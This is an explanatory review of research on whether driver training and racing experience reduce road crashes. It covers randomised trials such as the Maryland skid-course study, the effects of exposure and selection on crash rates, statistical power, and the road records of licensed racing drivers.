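# Do skilled and specially trained drivers crash less? The evidence and its explanations

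## What the claim says and how driving is studied

Driver training teaches people how to handle a car and how to behave on the road. It ranges from lessons before the licence test to courses in which experienced drivers practise emergency braking or correcting a skid. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, trace the first known curriculum to Minnesota in 1916. Governments, insurers and employers have backed driver training because drivers' errors contribute to many crashes, and a driver who controls the car better should make fewer errors. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, once looked into a "Master Driver's License" that would give special privileges to people of proven high skill.

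Crash records give this reasoning mixed support. In several studies, racing drivers, graduates of skid courses and teenagers who had taken driver education crashed as often as comparable drivers, or more often. Other studies found a benefit.

People who cite these results may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest is that skilled groups crash no less than other people. Comparing the groups' records is enough to test this, and it can be true even if skill protects drivers, because skilled drivers may also be younger, drive further or like speed more. A stronger claim is that training does not lower crashes. This is a causal claim, so trained drivers should be compared with how the same people would have done untrained. The strongest claim is that training raises crashes. Supporting it requires a measured increase and preferably an explanation, such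 as that trained teenagers get their licences sooner and so spend more time on the road. Evidence for the weakest claim does not settle the other two, because a racing driver with a bad road record may have had one before taking up racing.

Saying that trained drivers crash "no less" can mean that their crash rate is about equal to everyone else's, that it is higher, or that the study counted too few crashes to tell. Farmer and Wells offered a free 90-minute skid-avoidance course to a randomly chosen half of about 3,000 Maryland teenagers. Police recorded 100 crashes in each half over roughly two years. The ratio of the two crash rates was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.34, so the result is compatible with anything from a cut of about a quarter to a rise of about a third.

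Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2003) got a much more precise result in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by fixed rules. They pooled 15 randomised trials and got a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.01. They concluded that even modest benefits can be excluded. This goes a little far, because they rated the quality of the trials as poor, and 20 of the 24 trials in the review dealt with drivers who already had bad records, some of whom received only a letter or a manual. For advanced courses aimed at drivers in general, af Wåhlberg (2018), in *The effect of driver improvement interventions on crash involvement*, tabulates a pooled ratio of 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05, which leaves room for a reduction of up to 7%.

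Crashes are rare, so a study needs many drivers to compare two groups' crash rates precisely. The precision of the ratio between the rates depends on the number of crashes. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the crash counts in the two groups. With 100 crashes in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% below the estimate to 32% above it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 10%, a study needs nearly 1,500 crashes in the untrained group. At the Maryland teenagers' crash rate, that means more than 20,000 drivers in each group. The road-safety researcher Raymond Peck, whom af Wåhlberg cites, also estimated that a study would need tens of thousands of drivers.

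### Skill, style and the self-paced task

The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, distinguishes what a driver can do from what a driver does. Driving skill, which Evans calls driver performance, is the ability to control the vehicle, perceive and react. A companion chapter, *Driver performance* (2004), also includes knowledge and cognitive ability. Driving style, which Evans calls driver behavior, is how fast someone habitually drives, how closely they follow, when they overtake and whether they obey the rules. *A Review of Research on Driving Styles and Road Safety* treats styles as habits that grow out of a person's dispositions and out of social norms and cultural values, which suggests that an afternoon of braking practice might not change them much.

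Skill also consists of several abilities. Decades of research have found no clear link between crash risk and visual acuity, the most basic measure of eyesight, and crash rates are lowest at about age 45, when acuity has already begun to decline. However, crash risk is correlated with the useful field of view, the area from which a person can take in useful information at one glance. A course may therefore improve one ability without changing the one that matters for crash risk.

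Researchers can measure skill in a laboratory, in a simulator or on a test track. Style is harder to measure because it is how people drive when nobody has set them a task. Evans judged in 2004 that solid data on style were scarce, but phones have since made it easier to observe. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial now under way in Pennsylvania, in which an app records new drivers' hard braking, speeding and phone use for six months after they get a licence.

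The distinction matters because ordinary driving is self-paced, meaning that drivers set its difficulty by choosing their speed, their gaps and when to overtake. Evans took the term from Näätänen and Summala (1976). Someone who gains skill can keep driving as before with a wider safety margin, or can go faster, accept smaller gaps or make a phone call. In a study of crashes on 60 km/h streets in Adelaide, the risk of a crash that sent someone to hospital roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, though Evans cautions that people who speed may be riskier drivers in other ways too.

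Bus drivers differ from ordinary drivers because a route and a timetable largely determine how difficult their driving is. Evans's *Driver Behavior* (1991), an earlier version of the 2004 chapter, covers three studies. Among Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers, in research spanning 1947 to 1973, scores on performance tests correlated strongly with crash rates. In Calgary, bus drivers who processed information better in the laboratory had fewer crashes at work. A British study's result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. These are correlations, and the British one is weak, but they fit the idea that skill reduces crashes when drivers cannot trade it for speed. The bus studies cannot show how much of any gain from skill ordinary drivers trade away.

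### Three ways to count crashes

A crash rate divides the number of crashes by a quantity such as people, licence holders or kilometres driven, and the choice of divisor can reverse a result. Suppose that 1,000 pupils take a driving course and 1,000 similar pupils do not. Of the trained pupils, 800 get a licence, drive 8 million kilometres in a year and have 80 crashes. Of the untrained pupils, 600 get a licence, drive 6 million kilometres and have 66 crashes. The trained pupils do worse per person, with 80 crashes per thousand against 66. But they do better per licence holder, with 100 per thousand against 110, and per kilometre, with 10 per million against 11. The rate per person reflects the course's whole effect on crashes, including the effect of extra licences and extra driving, so it matters most to a government deciding whether to pay for the course. When everyone in a group already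 drives, it is the same as the rate per driver. The rate per kilometre comes closer to measuring how safely people drive once they are on the road. The choice of divisor also mattered in a British experiment from 1973 that Farmer and Wells describe. Trained students had fewer crashes per person than untrained ones, but the rates per mile did not differ.

### What each kind of study can show

In a record comparison, the simplest design, researchers compare the official crash records of a group, such as holders of a racing licence, with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. This shows whether the groups differ, but not why. Early research on driver education relied heavily on such comparisons and was mostly favourable. A 1954 summary covered 17 evaluations, 13 of them positive. Critics then looked at who had taken the courses. According to Farmer and Wells, one team found in 1969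 that the graduates were more often female, came from richer families and drove fewer miles afterwards. Any of these differences could produce a better crash record even if the course had no effect.

A before-and-after study compares drivers who trained before a reform with those who trained after it. If a country changes its training for all new drivers on a given date and nobody can opt out, personal choice no longer decides who gets the new training. But roads, cars, policing and the amount of driving change over the same years, so a careful study also follows a group that the reform did not affect. Denmark introduced a new programme in 1986, and drivers who took it had better crash records than those who had taken the old one. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, call this result encouraging but warn that selection may have contributed to it.

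In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the training, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. This is the best design for questions of cause, provided that the analysis keeps the groups as the lottery formed them. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they took the training. In the Maryland trial, only 234 of the 1,481 teenagers offered a skid course completed it. They had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 9.1 for those who passed it up, which looks like a cut of a quarter. But the rates for the two randomised groups were almost the same, at 8.7 and 8.6. The lower rate among those who completed the course rests on only 12 crashes, and it may reflect the kind of family that accepts such an offer as well as any effect of the course. The drawback of intention-to-treat analysis is that low participation can hide a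 real benefit. Because only 16% took part, even a real benefit of a quarter would have lowered the whole group's rate by only about 4%, far too little for this trial to detect.

Because crashes are rare, many researchers measure something else, such as driving skill or traffic offences. Ker and colleagues did not count skill as an outcome because they could not be certain that better skill means fewer crashes. Traffic offences are more common than crashes, but af Wåhlberg puts the correlation between the two at only about 0.18. The Pennsylvania trial will use hard braking as its main sign of crash risk, which lets it work with about 1,000 learners. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in December 2027. The review *Association between driver training, involvement in four‐wheeled motor sport, and crashes* (Heesch and Ng, 2017) reports that many evaluations of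 learner training drew the trained and untrained groups from different populations, asked people to report their own crashes, or followed them for less than a week.

Af Wåhlberg argues that most evaluations may understate the effect of training. Courses can affect only the crashes a driver causes, yet nearly all studies also count crashes in which somebody else hit the driver. To estimate the difference, af Wåhlberg took records of Swedish bus drivers, deleted about a tenth of the crashes they had caused, as if a course had prevented them, and measured the "effect" both ways. The effect was 15 to 30% larger when he counted only the crashes the drivers had caused. The point is sound, but the correction is small and would raise the 2% reduction in Ker and colleagues' pooled result to less than 3%.

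### The 2021 review of reviews

The broadest summary of the training research is a systematic review of systematic reviews. In *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021) found seven reviews published between 1999 and 2019, covering 83 studies of training before and after licensing. They rated six of the seven reviews as high in quality. Training improved driving performance and drivers' opinion of their own ability, and may have slightly reduced traffic offences, but it did not reduce crashes or injuries.

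This gives fairly good support to the claim that training does not lower crashes, but only for the courses people have tested. It is weaker evidence about the young drivers who dominate the debate, because 45 of the 83 studies come from three reviews of drivers aged 55 and over. Some studies probably appear in more than one review. The seven reviews also do not entirely agree. The newest review of older drivers reported that courses tailored to the individual improved outcomes, including crashes. Akbari and colleagues did not pool the numbers. They suspect that the teaching methods were poor or the course content was wrong, so better courses might work. A small benefit could also have gone undetected. Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite Peck's estimate that conventional driver education might lower crashes per licensed driver by 0 to 5% in the first 6 to 12 months.

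Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues (2022) examined 35 reviews in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* and found no evidence that courses for licensed drivers prevent crashes. This finding rests on the same work by Ker and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Other measures do reduce crashes. Police checkpoints for drink-driving were associated with 17% fewer crashes, and electronic stability control, which automatically brakes single wheels when a car begins to slide, was associated with 49% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Better control of a car can evidently prevent crashes, at least when an automatic system in the car provides it.

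## How exposure and selection distort comparisons of crash rates

Exposure means how much, where and when someone drives, and so how often they could crash. Suppose skilled drivers average 0.12 crashes a year and other drivers 0.08, so the skilled group crashes 1.5 times as often per driver. If the skilled drivers cover 20,000 km a year and the others 12,000 km, the skilled group has 6.0 crashes per million kilometres and the others 6.7, a ratio of 0.9. As with the trained pupils in the earlier example, which group looks safer depends on what the crashes are divided by. This matters for groups such as racing drivers, who may drive more or less on ordinary roads than other people.

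Dividing crashes by distance is meant to account for differences in how much people drive. This is fair only if crashes rise in proportion to distance, so that someone who drives twice as far has twice as many crashes, and the evidence is strongly against such a proportional relationship.

### Low-mileage bias

Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argued that even among equally competent drivers, crashes would not rise in proportion to miles driven. People who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets with two-way traffic, while people who drive a lot cover most of their distance on freeways, where the task is simpler. Langford, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *A Re-Assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk*, cite Janke's figure of 2.75 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

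Crash rates per kilometre make people who drive little look more dangerous than they are, which researchers call low-mileage bias. For example, two equally good drivers might each drive 5,000 km a year on ordinary roads, while one of them also drives 15,000 km on freeways. At Janke's ratio, the one who drives further would have about twice as many crashes over four times the distance, and therefore about half the crash rate per kilometre.

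Most tests of the idea have concerned older drivers, who tend to drive short distances and appear dangerous when crashes are counted per kilometre. Langford and colleagues review tests from Finland, France and the Netherlands, the largest covering 47,502 Dutch drivers. Among Dutch people who drove similar distances, drivers aged 75 and over crashed less than other age groups, except among those who drove very little. In that group the older drivers crashed more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

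Langford and colleagues then studied 905 New Zealanders aged about 80 and over. Those who drove 20 km or less a week had 568 crashes per 10 million kilometres, compared with 61 for those who drove more than 200 km. Yet 11.8% of those who drove least had crashed in the previous two years, compared with 15.9% of those who drove most. The ninefold gap per kilometre therefore comes from dividing their crashes by a much shorter distance.

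Part of the gap is probably measurement error, because people are bad at estimating how far they drive. *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data* compares the estimates of 159 drivers aged 70 or more with data from logging devices in their cars. Almost half chose the wrong distance category, and some misjudged their distance by up to 20,000 km. If someone drives 6,000 km a year but reports 3,000, they are counted as a low-mileage driver and their calculated crash rate is twice the true one, so errors alone can produce a low-mileage bias. Using odometer readings reduces the bias but does not remove it.

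Research on drivers of all ages also finds that crashes rise less than in proportion to mileage. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991), in *The accident liability of car drivers*, surveyed just over 18,500 British drivers and modelled how many crashes each would have in a year. Their model allowed for age, experience, sex, social group, type of road and driving in the dark. Expected crashes were proportional to annual mileage raised to the power 0.279, so doubling the mileage multiplied them by only 2^0.279, or about 1.21. These drivers also estimated their own mileage, and random errors in such estimates tend to make the effect of mileage look smaller than it is.

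*Driver mileage and accident involvement* (2022), a research synthesis, rates most studies as methodologically weak. The few that control for other differences between drivers consistently find that crashes rise more slowly than distance driven. Crashes are approximately proportional to the square root of distance, so drivers who cover twice the distance have about 41% more crashes.

If crashes rise with the square root of distance, the skilled drivers in the invented comparison, who cover 20,000 km, should have √(20/12), or 1.29, times as many crashes as the drivers who cover 12,000 km. They have 1.5 times as many, which is 16% more than expected for that distance. With the British exponent of 0.279, the excess is 30%. The same data that made the skilled group look 10% safer per kilometre now make it look clearly less safe.

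Whether that correction is right depends on why high-mileage drivers crash less per kilometre. *If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* lists four reasons: they may use safer roads, have more practice, or take extra care because they are on the road so much, and poor drivers may avoid driving. When Maycock and colleagues added road type and darkness to their model, the exponent hardly changed, so Janke's explanation is probably not the full one. The correction is proper if safer roads are the reason, but if practice is the reason, it removes part of the benefit of skill that the comparison should measure. A study that records only total distance cannot distinguish between these explanations.

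Crash rates can also use other measures of exposure as the divisor. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, applied four of them to the same records of drivers killed in the United States from 2002 to 2012. Their own measure, risk-exposure density, multiplies the number of trips by the average minutes per mile, because slow travel usually means city streets. The table gives men's risk relative to that of men aged 60 to 69.

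| Divisor | Aged 16–20 | Aged 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 2.97 | 1.30 |
| Miles | 3.90 | 1.73 |
| Minutes | 3.77 | 1.44 |
| Risk-exposure density | 2.88 | 1.09 |

The youngest men appear about three to four times as likely to die, whichever measure of exposure is the divisor. For men of 70 and over, the excess risk ranges from 9% to 73%, so whether they look dangerous depends largely on the divisor. Risk-exposure density is not a neutral measure either, because it does not rise when someone makes the same number of trips but doubles both the distance and the time spent driving.

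Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, would replace kilometres with a count of the events that can turn into a crash, such as meeting oncoming traffic, changing lanes or turning at a junction. Cars may increasingly be able to record these events. Janke preferred induced exposure, which needs only crash records. It estimates how much a group is on the road from how often other people crash into its members.

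### Who chooses to take a course

Trained and untrained drivers may differ in several ways, including exposure. Selection refers to differences that existed before the training and determined who took it. It probably explains much of the early enthusiasm for driver education. The 1954 summary included 13 favourable evaluations, two unfavourable ones and two with mixed results. Farmer and Wells also cite a 1964 review by Allgaier of 30 studies, most of them favourable.

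According to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009), these results fuelled the growth of high-school driver education in the United States, from about 200,000 pupils in 1947 to about 1.3 million in 1967. In 1966 Congress made driver education a priority and offered the states matching funds.

McGuire and Kersh showed in 1969 how graduates differed from other drivers. The differences in sex and mileage alone can make an ineffective course appear to reduce crashes. Suppose that young men average 0.10 crashes a year and young women 0.06, and that a course has no effect. If women make up 60% of the graduates and 40% of the other drivers, the graduates average 0.076 crashes and the others 0.084, a difference of about 10%. If the graduates also drive a fifth less, their crash rate is another 11% lower under the square-root rule. The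 course would then appear to cut crashes by nearly 20%.

Selection can also make a course look less effective than it is, since worried parents may enrol the teenagers they think most likely to crash. TIME's *The highway can driving be taught* described an uncontrolled comparison in which driver-education graduates had an accident rate 15% higher than that of untrained drivers, but there were only 34 graduates, far too few to show anything. McGuire concluded that supporters of driver education now had to prove that it worked, and that some of the money going into courses should pay for tests of their value.

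Selection can also bias a randomised experiment if researchers compare only the people who finished the course and got a licence. De Winter and Kovácsová (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, give an example from a large trial in Georgia, where the original groups matched on school grades. However, 65% of those who completed the fullest course had high grades, compared with 60% of the control group.

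The Automobile Association, a British motoring organisation, set up an experiment meant to control for such differences, and the University of Salford ran it from 1968 to 1972. Sixth-form students, in their last two years of school, received a full driving course, a pre-driver course, simulator training or no formal training. In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Driver Education in Reducing Accidents*, Raymond, Jolly and colleagues (1973) reported that the course helped students reach driving-test standard with fewer hours behind the wheel. Trained students also wore seat belts more and had fewer accidents.

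However, as the first section noted, the crash rates per mile did not differ. Raymond, Risk and Shaoul (1976), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Driver Education*, followed the students for up to five years, and the only difference they found between the groups was that those who had taken the full course drove less. This, rather than safer driving, is the most likely reason for their better record.

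Low-mileage bias makes even this reading uncertain. A group that drives less should normally have a higher crash rate per mile. If the trained students drove a fifth less, for example, the square-root rule predicts that their rate per mile would be about 12% higher than the untrained students'. An equal rate would then be better than expected and might hide a small benefit from the training.

It is also unclear why the trained students drove less. The course may have made them drive less, or it may have attracted students who would have driven less anyway. Farmer and Wells describe the assignment to groups as random, but *The Use of Accidents and Traffic Offences as Criteria for Evaluating Courses* (Shaoul, 1975) calls the design quasi-experimental, a term for studies that lack full random assignment. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan,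 2001), a review of randomised trials, excluded the experiment.

### The Maryland trial

The trial of skid-avoidance training in Maryland lets researchers compare the same teenagers in two ways, grouped by their own choice or by lottery. The course normally cost $225 and was taught one-on-one. In a large empty parking lot, a hydraulic frame bolted to the car lifted it to reduce the tyres' grip, so students felt the car slide at 10 to 20 mph. The instructors focused more on avoiding skids, by slowing down and steering smoothly, than on recovering from them.

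Of the 1,481 teenagers invited to take the course, 234 completed it and another 105 accepted but never came. Farmer and Wells did not know when each teenager got a licence or how far each one drove. They measured exposure in days since the end of basic driver education, which counts a teenager with no licence the same as one who drives every day.

Teenagers who completed the course had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, and the rest of those invited had 9.1. Fault records give a reason to doubt that the course produced this gap. The trained teenagers were at fault in 10 of their 12 crashes and the others in 59 of their 88, so their rates of at-fault crashes were fairly close, at 5.6 and 6.1. About four-fifths of the gap came from crashes in which the teenager was not at fault.

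The trained teenagers had only two crashes that were not their fault. Training in skid avoidance can do little to prevent such crashes, so by the logic of induced exposure, these teenagers may have driven less. In a later survey, 28% of them said they drove more than five hours a week, compared with 33% of those who had declined the course. But fewer than a third of the teenagers whom Farmer and Wells approached completed the survey, and the low crash count could also be due to chance.

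Farmer and Wells also tried to remove selection by matching the trained teenagers with 690 from the control group who resembled them in age, sex and type of neighbourhood. The trained teenagers still had 27% fewer crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% fewer to 39% more. Such matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how cautious the teenagers or their parents were. Only the lottery balances those, apart from chance differences, and the advantage disappears when the groups it created are compared.

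This intention-to-treat result is what a county needs to know if it is thinking of offering the course free to everybody. A parent would rather know what the course does for a teenager who takes it. To estimate that, Farmer and Wells used a method called instrumental variables, with the formula

D = (T − C) / (pT − pC).

T and C are the outcomes in the group offered the course and in the control group, and pT and pC are the shares of each group that took it. Here pT was 15.8%, and pC was 1.4% because 21 teenagers in the control group took the course on their own. The offer therefore changed whether 14.4% of teenagers took the course. If it had no effect on anyone else, any difference between the groups must come from this 14.4%, and dividing the average difference between the groups by 0.144 gives the effect on those teenagers.

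Farmer and Wells used the logarithms of the crash rates because they wanted a ratio. Before rounding, the ratio of the two rates is 1.009, and its logarithm is 0.0089. Dividing that by 0.144 gives 0.062, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.06, or 6% more crashes among those trained. The division also makes the margin of error about seven times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 7.59, so the data are compatible with a course that prevents 85% of crashes or one that multiplies them by more than seven. For traffic offences, the same step turned a 14% difference between the randomised groups into an estimated increase of 150%. Neither figure was statistically significant.

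The method also rests on assumptions that Farmer and Wells doubt in this case. Teenagers who accepted the offer knew they were part of an evaluation, which may have changed how they drove. Some families may have turned the course down because it was free and so seemed worth little. Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to teenagers whom a free offer persuades to take the course.

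Higher participation would have made the Maryland trial's estimate much more precise. In a similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, in 1991, 622 of 1,018 students volunteered. Their own high-school driving instructors recruited them, they trained alongside other students, and the schools provided vans to the site. With that level of participation and the same number of crashes, an estimate of no effect in Maryland would have had an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.6, which is still wide but would have ruled out the most extreme possibilities.

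### How many drivers a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If a share p₁ of untrained drivers and a share p₂ of trained drivers crash during the study, the number of drivers needed in each group is about

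n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 10% of drivers crashing to 9%, a study needs about 13,500 drivers in each group. Detecting a fall to 8% takes only about 3,200 per group, because doubling the effect cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

Few trials have come near these numbers. Roberts and Kwan include an Australian trial of school-age driver education with 779 learners, whose result is compatible with anything from 17% fewer drivers crashing to 23% more. For a New Zealand trial with 848 students, the range is from 24% fewer to 59% more. The Georgia trial had 16,338 students in three groups, but according to Williams and colleagues, even that was only enough to detect a difference of about 15% or more in crash rates. All three trials were probably too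 small to detect the effect of a course that prevented 5% of crashes.

Low participation greatly increases the number of drivers a trial needs. Halving the share of people who take a course because they were offered it roughly quadruples that number. Suppose a course lowers the share of its graduates who crash from 10% to 9%, but an offer changes whether people take it in only 14.4% of cases, as in Maryland. The crash rates of the randomised groups would then differ by 0.144 percentage points, and a trial would need about 680,000 teenagers in each group to detect the difference. By comparison, Maryland licensed about 34,000 drivers aged 16 and 17 in 2011 and 2012 combined.

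## The road records of racing drivers

Racing drivers make a good test case because they have practised controlling a car at speed far more than most people. In the early 1970s motoring enthusiasts widely believed that this practice made racers safer on ordinary roads. Evans quotes an editor of the American magazine *Road & Track*, who wrote in 1972 that "the licensed racer is far safer than ordinary chaps". The editor attributed this to practised skill, mental ability, awareness of hazards and a keen interest in driving well.

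At about that time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was considering a "Master Driver's License" based on the same belief. The license would have rewarded skill with special privileges, which makes sense only if highly skilled drivers are also safe.

Racing drivers are unusually skilled on a track. *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers* (2017) compared seven racing drivers with ten non-racing drivers as they lapped a simulated track as fast as they could. The racing drivers were faster, steered more actively and took a better line through the corners. The groups were small, and lap times do not measure how well someone notices hazards on the road, such as a child about to step off a pavement.

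### Three states and twelve comparisons

Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, tested the enthusiasts' belief. In 1971 they obtained the names and addresses of people in Florida, New York and Texas who held a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America. They compared these people's state driving records with those of other drivers from the same state.

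According to Heesch and Ng's review, each racer in Florida had one comparison driver of the same age, sex and race, each in New York had three of the same age, sex and licence type, and each in Texas had three of the same age and sex from the same area. The final sample was 447 racers and 1,053 other drivers. Given the matching ratios, these totals imply that 144 racers were from Florida and 303 were from the other two states combined. The racers were about 35 years old on average and only four were women, so the results provide little evidence about women or teenagers.

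The records began between 1965 and 1967, depending on the state, and ran to 1972. Williams and O'Neill compared crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations in each of the three states. The racers had the higher rate per driver in all twelve comparisons, and according to Evans most of the differences were considerable. The table shows how strong the statistical evidence is for each comparison.

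| Racers compared with other drivers | Florida | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Higher (p = 0.02) | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher, not significant |
| Speeding violations | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Other moving violations | Higher, not significant | Higher, not significant | Higher, not significant |
| Non-moving violations | Higher, not significant | Higher (p = 0.002) | Higher, not significant |

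The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if racers and other drivers had the same crash rate. Williams and O'Neill calculated it with a conditional binomial test, which takes the total number of crashes in a state as given and compares the racers' share of them with the share expected if the rates were equal. The expected share was about half in Florida, where the groups were the same size, and about a quarter in New York and Texas, where the comparison group was three times as large.

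The agreement of all twelve results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear in all four rows and someone who drives fast may well collect both tickets and crashes. Six of the twelve differences are statistically significant. The test treats every crash or ticket as an independent event, although some drivers have several, so the true p-values are probably somewhat larger. The New York result for crashes would still be significant after allowing for this, but the Florida one might not be.

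Evans considers the crashes more telling than the violations. A higher crash rate would refute a racer's argument that speeding does no harm when the driver is good enough to avoid a crash. Tickets also depend on where the police are watching and perhaps on how much attention a car attracts. The study clearly contradicts the belief that racers crash far less than other people, at least per driver, and it gives fairly good evidence that these racers crashed more.

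### Why the racers crashed more

One possible reason is that the racers drove further. Williams and O'Neill had self-reported mileage for the previous year for some of the New York drivers, and the racers reported driving more. The extra mileage did not account for all of their extra crashes and violations. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, racers would have to drive 2.25 times as far as other people to have 50% more crashes from mileage alone.

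However, the mileage check is weak. Williams and O'Neill thought the information too limited to support conclusions. One year's estimate is also a poor measure of how far someone drove over eight years, so mileage may explain more of the difference than their analysis suggested. They also had incomplete data on vehicle registrations, which would have made it hard to account for differences in the cars the two groups drove.

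Three other explanations remain. People who like risk may take up racing, in which case racers would have crashed more than others even if they had never raced. Racers may use their skill to drive faster on the road. Or their skill may prevent some crashes, but too few to offset their mileage and their liking for risk.

A simple equation shows why the study cannot separate these. Let R be the racers' crash rate per driver divided by that of the comparison drivers. Then

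R = M × P × K.

M is the part of the ratio that comes from driving further. P is how much more often these people would have crashed than others at the same mileage if they had never raced. K is the factor by which racing, with the skill it brings, changed their crash rate. K is above 1 if racing makes people drive faster and crash more, and below 1 if the skill protects them on balance.

Suppose that racers crash 1.5 times as often as other people and drive 50% farther. If crashes rise with the square root of distance, the extra driving would raise their crashes by about 22%, and something else must raise them by another 22%. Racing could have had no effect on people who would have crashed 22% more often anyway, given the same mileage. It could have raised crashes by 22% among otherwise ordinary drivers. Or it could have cut crashes by a fifth among people who would otherwise have crashed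 53% more often than others, because 1.53 × 0.8 is about 1.22. The driving records would look the same in all three cases.

The timing of the records gives some reason to take selection seriously. Heesch and Ng point out that the records mostly cover years before 1971, when the club supplied its list. Some of the crashes may have happened before the driver had ever raced, and racing cannot have caused those. If the researchers had known when each person started racing, they could have compared the same driver's record before and after. They would still have had to allow for age, because drivers usually crash less as they get older.

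The racers' excess of violations was clearest for speeding, while the differences in other moving violations were not significant in any state. This fits a particular liking for speed better than a general disregard for traffic rules. But the pattern does not show whether that liking drew these people to racing or they acquired it there.

Evans thinks it improbable that the racers would have crashed even more without their skill, but the data don't rule it out. In 1991 Evans concluded that higher skill is "not necessarily" associated with lower crash rates, but the 2004 version leaves out "necessarily". The earlier wording is better, because a study of one unusual group cannot show that skill and crash rates are unrelated among drivers in general.

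If highly skilled people crash more than others, giving them the extra privileges of a Master Driver's License is a bad idea, whether they were always risky drivers or became so through racing. Williams and O'Neill were therefore justified in saying that their results cast "considerable doubt" on the scheme, although a licence that also required a clean driving record would have selected different people. They were more careful about advanced courses in crash avoidance, urging only caution in assuming that these reduce crashes. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, because the value of a course depends on K, which the study could not estimate.

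### Later studies of people who race

Much of what people say about racing drivers' road records still rests on this one study, which is more than 50 years old. Heesch and Ng searched for all English-language research on four-wheeled motor sport and road safety and found six studies published up to 2016. Only Williams and O'Neill used official driving records. The other five were surveys, several of which dealt mainly with attitudes or grouped spectators with drivers. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with official crash records.

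One of the surveys, by Wymbs and colleagues in 2013, covered 221 young American men who had been diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as children and 139 who had not. Men who often took part in motor sport were more likely to report a road accident. Among those without ADHD, however, the only significant difference was in traffic citations. The survey also counted trail biking and driving all-terrain vehicles as motor sport, so it is weak evidence about trained racing drivers.

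A later and much larger Australian survey, *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four‐wheeled motor sport, and collisions* (Heesch and Ng, 2017), covered 3,050 people who had taken part in motor sport. Most had competed in more than ten events, and at least 96% had competed as drivers, not only as passengers. The most common events were circuit sprints, hillclimbs and motorkhanas, which test precise manoeuvring.

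Heesch and Ng compared the competitors with two groups who had neither raced nor taken an advanced driving course. The first was 588 members of the RACQ, a Queensland motoring club. The second was 806 members of an online survey panel, chosen to resemble the competitors in age, sex and area. The table shows the share of each group who said they had been the driver in a collision in the previous five years. Only collisions that injured someone or caused more than $1,000 of damage counted.

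| Distance driven per year | Motor sport participants | Motoring-club members | Survey panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 km | 13.3% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to under 20,000 km | 16.5% | 18.9% | 9.2% |
| 20,000 km or more | 18.9% | 18.1% | 19.3% |
| All | 17.2% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The motor sport participants did about as well as the motoring-club members but worse than the panel. About half of them drove at least 20,000 km a year, compared with about a fifth of the panel. If the panel members had driven the same mix of distances as the motor sport participants, about 14.4% of them would have had a collision. Mileage therefore accounts for about half of the gap between these two groups, which fits Williams and O'Neill's finding that it explained only part of the difference.

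Only one of the six comparisons within the distance bands was statistically significant. Among people who drove between 10,000 and 20,000 km, the motor sport participants had about 1.9 times the panel's odds of a collision (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.9). Age, sex and attitudes to driving did not explain the difference. But if racing makes people crash more, it is hard to see why the effect would disappear among those who drive the most, and Heesch and Ng had no explanation for this.

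Neither comparison group is ideal. The panel matched the motor sport participants more closely in age and sex; 43% of the motoring-club members were women, compared with 8% of the participants. The club members had also chosen to answer a survey about driving, and 64% of them said they were interested in motor sport, compared with 35% of the panel. The club members and motor sport participants may have had equal collision rates partly because both groups were car enthusiasts.

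The survey also relied on people's memory and honesty. The sport's governing body had invited the motor sport participants, who may have wanted to make the sport look good. The Australian Institute of Motor Sport Safety and the RACQ each paid for part of the research. Like the American records, the answers don't support the idea that people who race are much safer on the road, but they are weaker evidence that such people crash more.

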